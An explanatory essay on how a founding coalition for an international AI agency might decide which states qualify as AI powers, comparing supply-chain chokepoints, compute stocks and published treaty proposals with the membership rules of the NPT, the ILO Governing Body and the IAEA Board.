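# Defining which states count as AI powers for a founding coalition

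## What is a founding coalition, and why does its boundary need a definition?

A founding coalition is the limited group of states that writes the first rules of an international body before other states join. For artificial intelligence (AI), people usually have in mind an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for nuclear material and sends inspectors to check compliance. Proposals for an AI version often start with a few leading states instead of every government, so they need a way to decide which states lead. An AI power is a state whose participation a founding coalition needs because of what that state can build, hold or withhold in AI. A qualification rule is the test, list or procedure that determines which states are founders.

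### What the agency would do, and why start small

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided international rulemaking on AI into four jobs: setting safety standards, helping governments apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched how one agency might do most of this by writing standards for the largest AI systems, checking that companies and governments keep to them, and spreading access to the technology. Checking might begin with comparing companies' published policies against their conduct and end with auditors inside data centres. A separate treaty would press countries to comply by barring those without an agency-certified system of AI regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic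 in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI had asked for an organisation with a further power, through which the world could coordinate on "slowing frontier development when needed".

The main argument for starting with a few states is that they can act sooner. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, argues that waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis", and that a coalition of committed states and institutions could start work and gain legitimacy over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) adds a reason specific to AI. The technical limits in its draft treaty will need frequent revision, and each additional government that must consent makes revision slower.

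UN Secretary-General António Guterres takes the other side. He told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The occasion was the launch of a China-led body with 29 founding members, far fewer than all states. The two positions are compatible if the founders only go first and other countries follow on fair terms, though the fairness of those terms depends a good deal on who writes them.

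### From chip design to trained model

What a state can build, hold or withhold depends on its place in a long supply chain. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, describes most of that chain.

The chain starts with Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which design AI chips. These processors are specialised for doing enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most of these companies own no factory, so they send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan.

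Fabrication needs machines and materials from elsewhere. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon disc. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Five firms supply about 90% of the silicon discs, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers use in tiny amounts.

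The factory makes logic dies, which do the arithmetic. A die needs fast access to data, so each AI chip also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make essentially all HBM. Advanced packaging then joins the die and memory into one working unit, and TSMC does most of that too. A frontier chip needs all three inputs, as Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* points out, so a shortage of any one limits how many chips can be made.

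Finished chips go into data centres, where thousands of them run together, each drawing about as much power as a microwave oven. The host state is the state where the data centre stands. It can differ from the headquarters state, where the company that owns the chips is based. The last step is training, in which a developer runs a model on a very large set of chips, often for months, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The same kinds of chip then run the model for its users.

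### Measuring compute

Compute is the capacity of these chips to train and run AI models. Counting chips is a poor way to measure it, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of that chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

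Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. That comparison uses calculations on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues, who needed a definition that could be used in a treaty, fixed the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or a "total processing performance" of 15,824 (989 × 16). The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers seldom matters much, because a chip is usually twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. A bigger weakness is that the unit compares chips' specifications, and chips in use can fall short of those by different amounts.

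The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster larger than sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

### Three candidate tests

One possible rule admits states that are home to a frontier AI company, meaning a developer whose best models are at or near the most capable in the world. Belfield instead defines frontier AI by the size of the training run together with the risk to national security, and expects five to ten companies to matter. A regulator can know the size of a training run before the model exists, but size becomes a less reliable measure of who leads as training grows more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so a company can stay at the frontier without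 setting a record for size.

Another rule admits states with large stocks of compute. It would produce a very short list, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). It can be unclear which state controls a chip, though, because the chip may sit in one country, belong to a company in another and serve customers in a third. This makes the rule harder to apply, even though it sounds like the most objective of the candidates.

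The remaining rule admits states that control a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that one state's refusal would stop or badly slow the others. Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, measured how few suppliers each step has by squaring every supplier's market share, adding the squares and multiplying by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. These are Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026:

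| Step | Share of the largest suppliers | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | about 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

By Belfield's count, many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each item that the nuclear-exporting states jointly control has 6 to 59.

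A chokepoint requires both a high score and a customer with no substitute. Refusal to supply then matters much more than price. Akimitsu reasons that an input such as gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise barely changes the total. Without the gallium, nobody can make the chip.

The index also counts firms, but a coalition consists of states. When Akimitsu counted frontier models by developer, the score stayed near 500. When he counted them by the developer's country, it passed 5,000, because American and Chinese organisations release most of them. A market can therefore look competitive when measured by firm and still depend on two governments. Holding a chokepoint also doesn't make a state self-sufficient. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that South Korea's memory producers rely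 on imported machinery and chemicals.

### The purpose decides the test

It is tempting to ask which of these tests is correct. None of them is, until somebody says what the coalition is for.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards superintelligent AI, shows why. Its fourth article bans training runs above 10^24 operations and obliges each government to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from starting one. The ban works only to the extent that it covers the places where developers train. The fifth article requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter, so it depends on the states that host clusters, including those with no AI developer of their own. The sixth requires tracking new chips from the factory onwards, through memory, packaging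 and assembly, so it depends on the states where that work happens.

These groups differ in size as well as membership. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold, because a small number of factories produce virtually all the high-end ones. A body that monitors production could therefore start with a handful of governments, while one that inspects data centres has to operate wherever the chips have gone. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, but they expect clusters below about 100 to be difficult to find.

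Whether a coalition needs the Netherlands depends on the coalition's task. One formed to control the making of advanced chips can hardly do without it, since the Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine. A coalition that only approved or refused the largest training runs would lose little without it, because according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products) come from the United States and China.

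However, a limit on training must also constrain states that never signed, and the draft treaty would do this partly by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, which makes Dutch export licences matter again. A qualification rule therefore has to account for both what the coalition's rules require and how the coalition plans to enforce them on outsiders.

### Labels that measure something else

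Rankings of national AI strength differ depending on the measure, and they don't show which states could withhold something that AI training elsewhere needs. In Stanford HAI's figures, the United States leads in notable models, with 50 in 2025 to China's 30, while China leads in publications, citations and patents. South Korea has the most AI patents per head, and Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head. But Switzerland's concentration of researchers gives its government very little to withhold from a training run in the United States.

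"Middle power" is a diplomatic term for states below the first rank in size and influence, and it covers states in quite different positions. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that private AI investment in the United States reached nearly $286 billion in 2025 and that no coalition of middle powers could match such spending. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge emphasizes that some of the same countries have leverage far beyond their diplomatic weight because of their position in the supply chain. Both points are right, since a state that cannot compete may still be able to stop others from competing.

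"AI sovereignty" is a closer concept, but it describes how well a state can manage without others, while AI power depends on how well others can manage without that state. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Brause and Mulani) places the Netherlands in the same "partially sovereign" tier as South Korea, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. As a source of AI power, however, the Dutch monopoly on lithography machines is not much like a large stock of imported chips.

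Calling a state "like-minded" is a judgement about its politics. theglobal.blog's *The politics of inevitability* (2026), a critical commentary, describes membership of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chips and minerals, as conditional on geopolitical alignment. Willingness alone is no better a guide to which states a coalition needs. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries, including the Netherlands, and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The United States and China did not sign, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026), and a limit on frontier training would mean little without them.

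### What the founders get, and what a gap costs

In the draft treaty, the founding members form an executive council that appoints the agency's director, adopts its budget and approves surprise inspections. Each member can veto the technical staff's decisions, including changes to the limits on training. Other parties may join the council's debates only if invited. A state outside the council would therefore be subject to training limits it had no vote on. But adding founders would make decisions harder to reach, because the council acts only by consensus and each new member could block it.

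Leaving out a state that the coalition needs is worse. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China halted together without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would likely take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses, and the second depends heavily on how easily outsiders could get chips, which in turn depends on the states that produce them. *The Closing Window* warns that tracking new production would become substantially harder if chipmaking spread to more places.

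A country's leverage can also be temporary. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that a country may be able to use its hold over the AI supply chain, or threaten to, only once before the affected companies find alternatives. A founder admitted because it controlled a chokepoint could therefore keep its veto long after losing that control, unless the qualification rule required founders to keep passing the test to hold their seats.

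## Which states do published proposals name as founders?

The four main proposals differ almost completely on founders, and no state is a founder in all of them. The draft agreement against premature superintelligence puts the United States and China in charge. Belfield's International AI Agency would probably start with American allies and leave China out. A proposed agreement among middle powers could begin without either superpower, and an Oxford blueprint for joint AI development excludes both.

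The argument for starting small and the main worry about it both predate these proposals. In 2023 Ho and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, wrote that aligned countries may form "governance clubs". A club decides more easily, but it may find it harder to enlist other countries later. They thought broad membership mattered most for long-term consensus, while smaller groups of frontier AI states, or of aligned states with the right expertise, might be the first to deal with urgent risks.

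They gave no example of a club that failed to grow for this reason, and one of their cases is evidence against it. Many governments follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, without being full members, because they think the standards benefit them. So a club can spread its rules if outsiders have a reason to want them. In most of the later proposals, access to AI chips is a large part of that reason, so it is odd that only Belfield gives the main chip suppliers a founding role.

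### With China or without it

Scher and colleagues choose founders by current power. Their Executive Council begins with only the United States and China, because they expect the two together to bring in nearly every other state, through influence and benefits where possible and sanctions where necessary. They anticipate adding states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development".

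The "or" joins two different tests. A test of significant power could admit a large military state with no special place in AI, while one of specific leverage could admit the Netherlands, a small state with one irreplaceable company. Scher and colleagues set no threshold for either, and the phrase comes from their explanatory text. Article III of the draft treaty itself says only that the council "initially consists of" the United States and China. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues deliberately take no position on who else should join and leave that to negotiation, where the outcome would depend on each state's bargaining position. That is probably realistic, but it means the draft names founders without giving a rule for who qualifies.

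A third member would also hold a lesser seat. The draft reserves several rights for the United States and China by name:

- American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, in writing and on site, any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.
- The technical body must pass the two governments everything it learns, unfiltered.
- The two governments interview AI researchers to check that nobody is doing banned research.

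If Japan joined the council, it would gain a veto there, but it would gain none of these rights unless the members also amended the other articles. It would also have to help fund the regular budget, which only council members pay for. The veto would still be valuable because it covers surprise inspections, and the draft does not stop a member from using it when its own site is under suspicion.

Belfield, writing in September 2024, saw an advantage in having every frontier state in one forum, because none could then undercut the others on safety. He thought this probably wouldn't happen because of the general hostility between Washington and Beijing, China's objections to American-led chip controls, and allied fears of Chinese espionage. He therefore expected an agency of American allies, which could grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced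 models. He listed the network's members as the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union. His proposal implies that founders would need a working system for regulating or testing frontier AI and good relations with Washington.

The plans disagree about China largely because they would enforce their rules differently. Belfield would enforce them by withholding chips, and he thinks chip-making states cooperate with American controls partly because they share American worries about China. That motive would mostly disappear if China became a founder. Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors inside both the United States and China, which requires Chinese consent.

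An agency without China could not inspect Chinese data centres, so it would depend on China being unable to make enough good chips of its own. Belfield judged that Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". A year later, Scher and colleagues noted that China's emerging domestic supply chain already produced some notable AI chips. Their plan avoids that dependence but needs the US and Chinese governments to agree on nearly everything, and they concede that neither was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt.

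### Starting without either superpower

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a summary of a longer paper by the same authors, starts from the possibility that neither superpower will act. It describes middle powers as states that cannot seriously compete in the AI race and cannot, acting alone, get a superpower to stop. This leaves them with a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with a superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty after it wins.

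The alternative is a treaty that names no founders and takes effect once its signatories represent at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Signing early places little burden on governments, because their obligations begin only at that threshold. After that, members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a state pursues dangerous research, penalties rise in agreed steps from stricter export controls to complete economic isolation. All members apply each penalty together, so that no single member faces all the retaliation. Each new member increases the disadvantage of staying out, until a superpower could badly weaken its rivals by joining. According to the proposal, even isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach.

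The threshold applies to the group as a whole, and it measures the wrong thing if the aim is to interrupt AI development. On rough current figures, India and the European Union together would meet both the GDP and population requirements. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands together would fall far short, with about 7% of world GDP and under 3% of world population, yet they could stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips. To do the same, India and the European Union would depend mainly on one Dutch company. Losing access to a fifth of the world economy would hurt, but the treaty relies first on a ban on hardware exports, and the threshold doesn't require any member to produce that hardware.

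Brookings notes that US export rules cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. A coalition of middle powers could refuse to sell such equipment to outsiders, but the US might still restrict sales between the coalition's members.

The coalition would also need a system for checking compliance, and the proposal suggests borrowing Articles IV to IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues. A coalition without the superpowers would have to rewrite those articles first, because Article IV makes medium-sized training runs depend on American and Chinese inspectors.

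*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses many of the same states but proposes that they jointly build frontier models. (The first author is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, while David Abecassis co-wrote the superintelligence treaty.) It calls these states AI bridge powers, meaning mid-sized economies that cannot reach the frontier alone but have enough computing power, talent and data to reach it together. The definition also includes a shared interest in protecting sovereignty and democratic values. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post about the blueprint on the OECD's AI site, defines the group more simply as the nations outside the "US-China duopoly".

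The post compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so sharing that cost saves the most money. Each country can then run its own copy.

It is less clear whether these states have enough to share. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian working in California, and although Canada can invite that researcher home, it can't stop other countries from benefiting from their work. Abecassis and colleagues credit the United States with computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100s in October 2025, China with 231,000, and the rest of the G7 with 79,000. These figures are based on data about AI supercomputers, so they fall far below the world's total stock, but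 the imbalance is clear.

The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing. The blueprint also includes a projection that a single leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, so Europe's entire commitment would buy roughly one such cluster. The blueprint argues that members need not match American spending, since DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier for less.

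Under this test, a state qualifies for what it could add to a joint project, which is little evidence of what others would lose if it refused to join. The project would also rely on the United States, which it leaves out. Abecassis and colleagues want members to avoid computing power located in or owned by other countries, but they advise putting models first instead of trying to end every dependence at once, so members would probably keep buying American chips for some years.

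A US government order can quickly end access to AI models. According to Brookings, an export-control directive in June 2026 required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

### What the proposals do with chip producers

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, the import ban that would back up his agency, is the only one of these plans built around suppliers. He says it "only needs the active participation of a small group" and names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile easily, so an importer that loses access soon falls behind.

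Even this list depends on which task the states are needed for. The agreement would begin with a register of who holds which chips, and Belfield thinks the register needs, at a minimum, reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. TSMC is Taiwanese and the other five are American. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments hardly matter for that step, but they do matter for preventing anyone from building a rival supply chain outside the register.

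His two institutions also have different members. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is on his list of safety institutes, although the European Union represents the Dutch. If the agency grew out of that network without adding Taiwan, Taiwan could end up refusing chips to a customer based on the judgment of a body in which it had no seat.

Supplying the United States with something essential also doesn't guarantee influence over it. If the United States shut its allies out of a joint project to develop frontier AI, Belfield suggests, they could start their own with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He rates this a distant second best, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could take over that role. South Korea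 therefore probably has less influence over the United States than its share of the memory chip market suggests.

Scher and colleagues need the same producers but give them duties instead of seats. Under Article VI, chip production must stop wherever the technical body cannot monitor it. Members can trade finished chips with one another under a presumption of approval, but every transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between two members, needs consensus on the Executive Council, because a factory can produce chips for many years after its owner leaves the agreement. The council may also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year.

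Under this arrangement, the Dutch company ASML could not ship a lithography machine to a South Korean factory unless the United States and China both agreed, and the Dutch government would have no vote.

It might accept that if the alternative were worse, but the draft's penalties for staying out would work better against importers than suppliers. Non-members lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, but the Netherlands makes that equipment. If it stayed outside, Article VI would not bind it, and the coalition would have to fall back on sanctions or cruder forms of pressure. Enforcement therefore depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan complying, whether or not they help write the rules. Scher and colleagues would presumably reply that two superpowers acting together can secure compliance without giving these states vetoes. That could well be true of one small supplier,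 but it is less certain if several negotiate as a group.

A supplier would do better to negotiate for a seat before signing, because a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A supplier that joined without a seat and later withdrew would lose much of the industry that had made other states want it to join.

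### Taiwan

Taiwan is the main maker of AI chips, and China, one of the draft treaty's two founders, claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates their plan and propose copying Taiwan's position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty but declares itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Under their proposal, Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and open its chip factories to inspection.

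This solves the inspection problem but does not address Taiwan's representation. Taiwan would take on a member's obligations, including possible limits on its most important export, with no way to gain a seat on the council that sets them. Belfield lists Taiwan alongside the other producing states, which is easier because China is not among his founders.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Founders named | Test implied | Chip-producing states | Taiwan |
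|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence treaty (Scher and colleagues) | United States and China | Power, or leverage over AI development | Monitored, with no reserved seats | Declares itself bound and admits inspectors |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | None fixed; probably US allies without China | Regulation or testing of frontier AI, and good relations with Washington | Japan and South Korea through the institute network, the Netherlands through the EU | Not in the network |
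| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Control of a step in chip supply | They are the founders | Listed like the others |
| Middle-power treaty (*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*) | None | 20% of world GDP and of world population, jointly | No special role in the summary | No provision in the summary |
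| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Mid-sized economies, as a class | Computing power, talent and data to pool | Members' dependence on outside suppliers continues at first | Criteria concern resources, not recognition |

### How a state left out at the start would get in

If a club makes later recruits harder to enlist, its terms for latecomers matter nearly as much as its founding list. None of the fifteen articles in the draft by Scher and colleagues covers accession, and the draft doesn't specify how a state becomes a party or how many must ratify before the agreement takes effect. Ordinary membership is probably meant to be easy, since Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join. But adding a member to the council requires the council's consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could keep a third state off it indefinitely. Members outside the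 council may recommend amendments, which the council has no duty to adopt, and attend a review conference every three years.

The paper also outlines a hypothetical path for the agreement. The United States and China begin with joint declarations and confidential disclosures to each other. Other countries then make voluntary disclosures in formats the first two have tested, and the two lead the talks on limiting training and monitoring chip production. Suppliers would be negotiating over arrangements that had already taken shape, which is roughly the problem Ho and colleagues had in mind.

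Belfield offers outsiders clearer terms, since a state that fails the agency's test for importing chips can comply later and try again. He still expects resentment, because the arrangement permits only some countries to have a dangerous capability, a complaint critics have long made about the NPT. He singles out the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips and, when he wrote, had no effective regulation of frontier AI. Under his rules they could earn the right to buy chips, but he describes no similar way for a large buyer to gain a say over the safeguards.

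## How have earlier treaties defined their leading states?

Governments have written rules to identify leading states since at least 1919, and unlike the AI proposals, those rules have a track record. Different rules relied on a past achievement, a statistical ranking, a mix of technology and supply, a list of names, a division of seats by economic interest or, in the G20's case, personal judgement.

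### A date that closed the list

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, has the simplest rule. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967 (text in East Germany's official gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). Five states met this definition: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had exploded its first bomb in October 1964. The cutoff had passed before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a weapon.

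The rule is easy to apply because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, and nobody has to collect statistics or weigh one kind of power against another. A state's classification determines its obligations. Under Article I of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer such weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", but they may keep their own. All other members must do without them and accept IAEA safeguards. Each of the five can also block any amendment, including one that would move the date.

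India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. None of these tests counts under the treaty, so India could join only by disarming, and it has never signed. A later cutoff date might not have brought India in, since Indian governments objected to having two classes of state at all. But the fixed date leaves the treaty's members no way to admit India as a nuclear power. They worked around this in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its members' nuclear export controls, exempted India from its ban on civil nuclear trade with countries that don't accept full safeguards.

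The definition suited a treaty meant to stop the number of nuclear powers from growing, but it is much less suitable for a body that needs today's leading states. The IAEA's Board of Governors uses a different rule, and India held a reserved seat from the Board's first year. In 1969 Pakistan argued that only nuclear-weapon states could claim permanent seats there, but it found little support, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history of how governments negotiated the Board's membership.

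### Turning "importance" into numbers

The closest precedent for ranking states by their weight in an industry is the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions. The Treaty of Versailles created it in 1919 with a Governing Body of 24 people, twelve of them representing governments. Eight of those twelve seats went to the members "of the chief industrial importance" (Office of the Historian, *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*). The treaty didn't define the phrase. It left disputes over which members qualified to the Council of the League of Nations, an executive body in which the main victors of the First World War held permanent seats.

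The phrase was a compromise. According to Gretschaninow's legal commentary *Die acht Staaten von größter wirtschaftlicher Bedeutung im Verwaltungsrat der Internationalen Arbeitsorganisation* (1935), Britain first proposed permanent seats for the five main victors. Smaller states, led by the Belgian delegate Emile Vandervelde, replied that any privileged seat should go to a state whose importance was relevant to the ILO's work, and that military power was not relevant. The British delegation then proposed the eight industrial states instead.

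A committee in London had to turn this into a list before the ILO's first conference. It chose seven indicators, four of them measuring a country's size and three measuring ratios. Gidney, in *The Development Dichotomy*, a history of the dispute, describes the scoring. The leading state on each indicator received 100 points, and every other state received points in proportion. The committee then doubled three of the scores:

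Total = 2 × (industrial workers + horsepower + merchant fleet) + railway length + the three ratios

The scores below come from a table that the ILO published in 1921, and they show how differently two countries could earn their points.

| Indicator | Weight | India | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial workers | 2 | 61.5 | 7.6 |
| Horsepower used in industry | 2 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Merchant fleet | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
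| Length of railways | 1 | 92.3 | 7.9 |
| Industrial workers as a share of population | 1 | 9.05 | 92.7 |
| Railway length per square kilometre | 1 | 3.8 | 37.7 |
| Horsepower per head | 1 | 0.9 | 46.0 |
| Weighted total | | 252.45 | 213.5 |

About 95% of India's total came from size, while more than four-fifths of Switzerland's came from ratios. Whether India was an important industrial state therefore depended on whether "importance" meant how much industry a country had or how industrialised it was. The treaty did not specify which meaning applied, and the committee's formula combined the two.

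The 1919 list named the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland, but it didn't really come from the formula. The committee's British member later admitted that good data had been too hard to collect in time, and that the committee had picked states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". The committee included Switzerland for its long history of promoting labour law, and Japan partly for being a great power. When the United States failed to join, Denmark provisionally took its place, despite ranking fourteenth in the later table.

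### India's protest

India complained within days. Its delegates argued that the ILO should count the workers its rules would affect, including farm labourers and artisans, and that a body with one Asian member was badly unbalanced. China, Siam and Persia were also angry about the lack of diversity, and South Africa and twenty Latin American states objected to Europe's near-monopoly.

India was a British colony, and a member of the British cabinet appointed its delegates, so this was not quite a revolt of the colonised. A seat for India would in practice give Britain another friendly vote, so the American representative had opposed seats for both India and Canada. Gidney thinks American suspicion of the British Empire played a prominent part in keeping India off the first list.

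The League Council put the matter off until 1922 and set up an expert committee. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini, a member of the committee, proposed eight new indicators. They covered migration, net production, foreign trade and workers who needed international protection, each measured as a total and as a ratio. The committee thought his system the most scientific available but rejected it because too few governments could supply the figures. India, for example, could not calculate its private wealth or its production. The seven old indicators stayed in use, with small improvements.

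Even with the indicators settled, the result depended on how the committee combined them. If it summed the index scores, India came eighth and took the last seat. If it ranked the states on each indicator and summed the ranks, India came eleventh, behind Sweden, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands.

India's delegates called the ranking method "hopelessly unscientific" and criticized its ratios by imagining a model state in the garden of the League's headquarters. Its railway barely fitted, its industrial population could sit on one chair, and its total population needed two. They wrote that the committee's system would make it the fourth most important industrial state in the world. Their arithmetic was right, since three perfect ratio scores were worth 300 points and Canada, then fourth in the table, had 291.

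The results depended as much on definitions as on arithmetic. The committee's tables credited India with 8 million industrial workers, but India claimed 12 million, plus 25.8 million agricultural workers. The Permanent Court of International Justice gave India's position some support in August 1922, when it ruled in a separate case that the ILO could regulate farm work. Poland, which had little access to the sea, wanted to leave out merchant shipping.

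In September 1922 the League Council settled on Germany, Belgium, Canada, France, Britain, India, Italy and Japan. Switzerland and Denmark lost their seats. The French representative conceded that "the man in the street" would think India a greater industrial state than Sweden, and the Council's report acknowledged that political considerations had counted. Gidney concludes that India owed its seat more to perceptions than to statistics. That is probably right about how the Council decided, and India had also privately threatened to cut its contribution to the League's budget. But the eight states chosen are also the top eight in the index table, so the statistics may have limited the bargaining more than the speeches suggest.

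An ILO commission then proposed reserving seats for only six named states, because everyone agreed on the top six but disagreed about the last two. India and Canada, which would have lost the seats they had just won, appealed to Britain for support. The conference voted 62 to 8 to keep all eight reserved seats.

### New indicators for the same members

The list lasted until 1934, when the United States and the Soviet Union joined and two members had to come off it to make room. The ILO's staff recalculated the seven indicators and found that India and Italy were the weakest. Britain would have lost a vote if India were removed, and removing Italy, a great power with a permanent seat on the League Council, seemed politically unthinkable.

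The staff proposed four different indicators, all of them measures of size: each state's assessed contribution to the League, a German research institute's table of industrial strength, the value of foreign trade and the total working population. India and Italy kept their seats, but Canada and Belgium, which fell to thirteenth place, lost theirs. The Governing Body approved the new list in January 1935 by 24 votes to 1, with Canada voting against.

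Belgium's fall was predictable from the old table. If the table had counted only its four measures of size, with the same weights, Belgium would have dropped from sixth to thirteenth and India would have risen from eighth to fourth.

Gretschaninow thought officials had clearly designed the new test to avoid an unwelcome result, and condemned the method as a threat to all trust. The ILO's representative in London denied a magazine's report about the affair, but the magazine refused to withdraw it. There was a respectable argument for change, because the old indicators ignored agriculture, which fell within the ILO's remit. But the organisation had tolerated that defect for twelve years and fixed it just when Italy was about to lose its place. Gretschaninow recommended that independent experts choose the indicators, without regard to any particular case, and that a different body apply them.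 That seems sensible for any rule that ranks states, though it wouldn't settle what "importance" means.

The ILO changed its measures several more times and has used nominal gross domestic product (GDP) since 1983. It now reserves ten seats, and India still has one. A single published figure leaves much less room for adjustment than seven weighted ones. But GDP has little specifically to do with labour, and the great-power list was rejected in 1919 for the same reason.

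### Seats for uranium producers

The IAEA's founders wanted both technically advanced states and uranium producers on its Board. Under the original rule, reproduced in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1958), five places went to the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source ..." (chiefly uranium and thorium). The most advanced member in each of eight world regions also qualified if its region had none of the five. Two more places went to "other producers of source materials", and the Statute named Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal as the candidates. One place went to a supplier of technical assistance, and the full membership elected the remaining ten.

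The producers helped draft the Statute. A timeline by the physics institute ICTP lists the eight states that began the drafting in 1955 as Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Portugal, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined them in 1956. Eleven of these twelve states received reserved seats on the first Board, and the Statute named the twelfth, Belgium, as eligible for a later turn.

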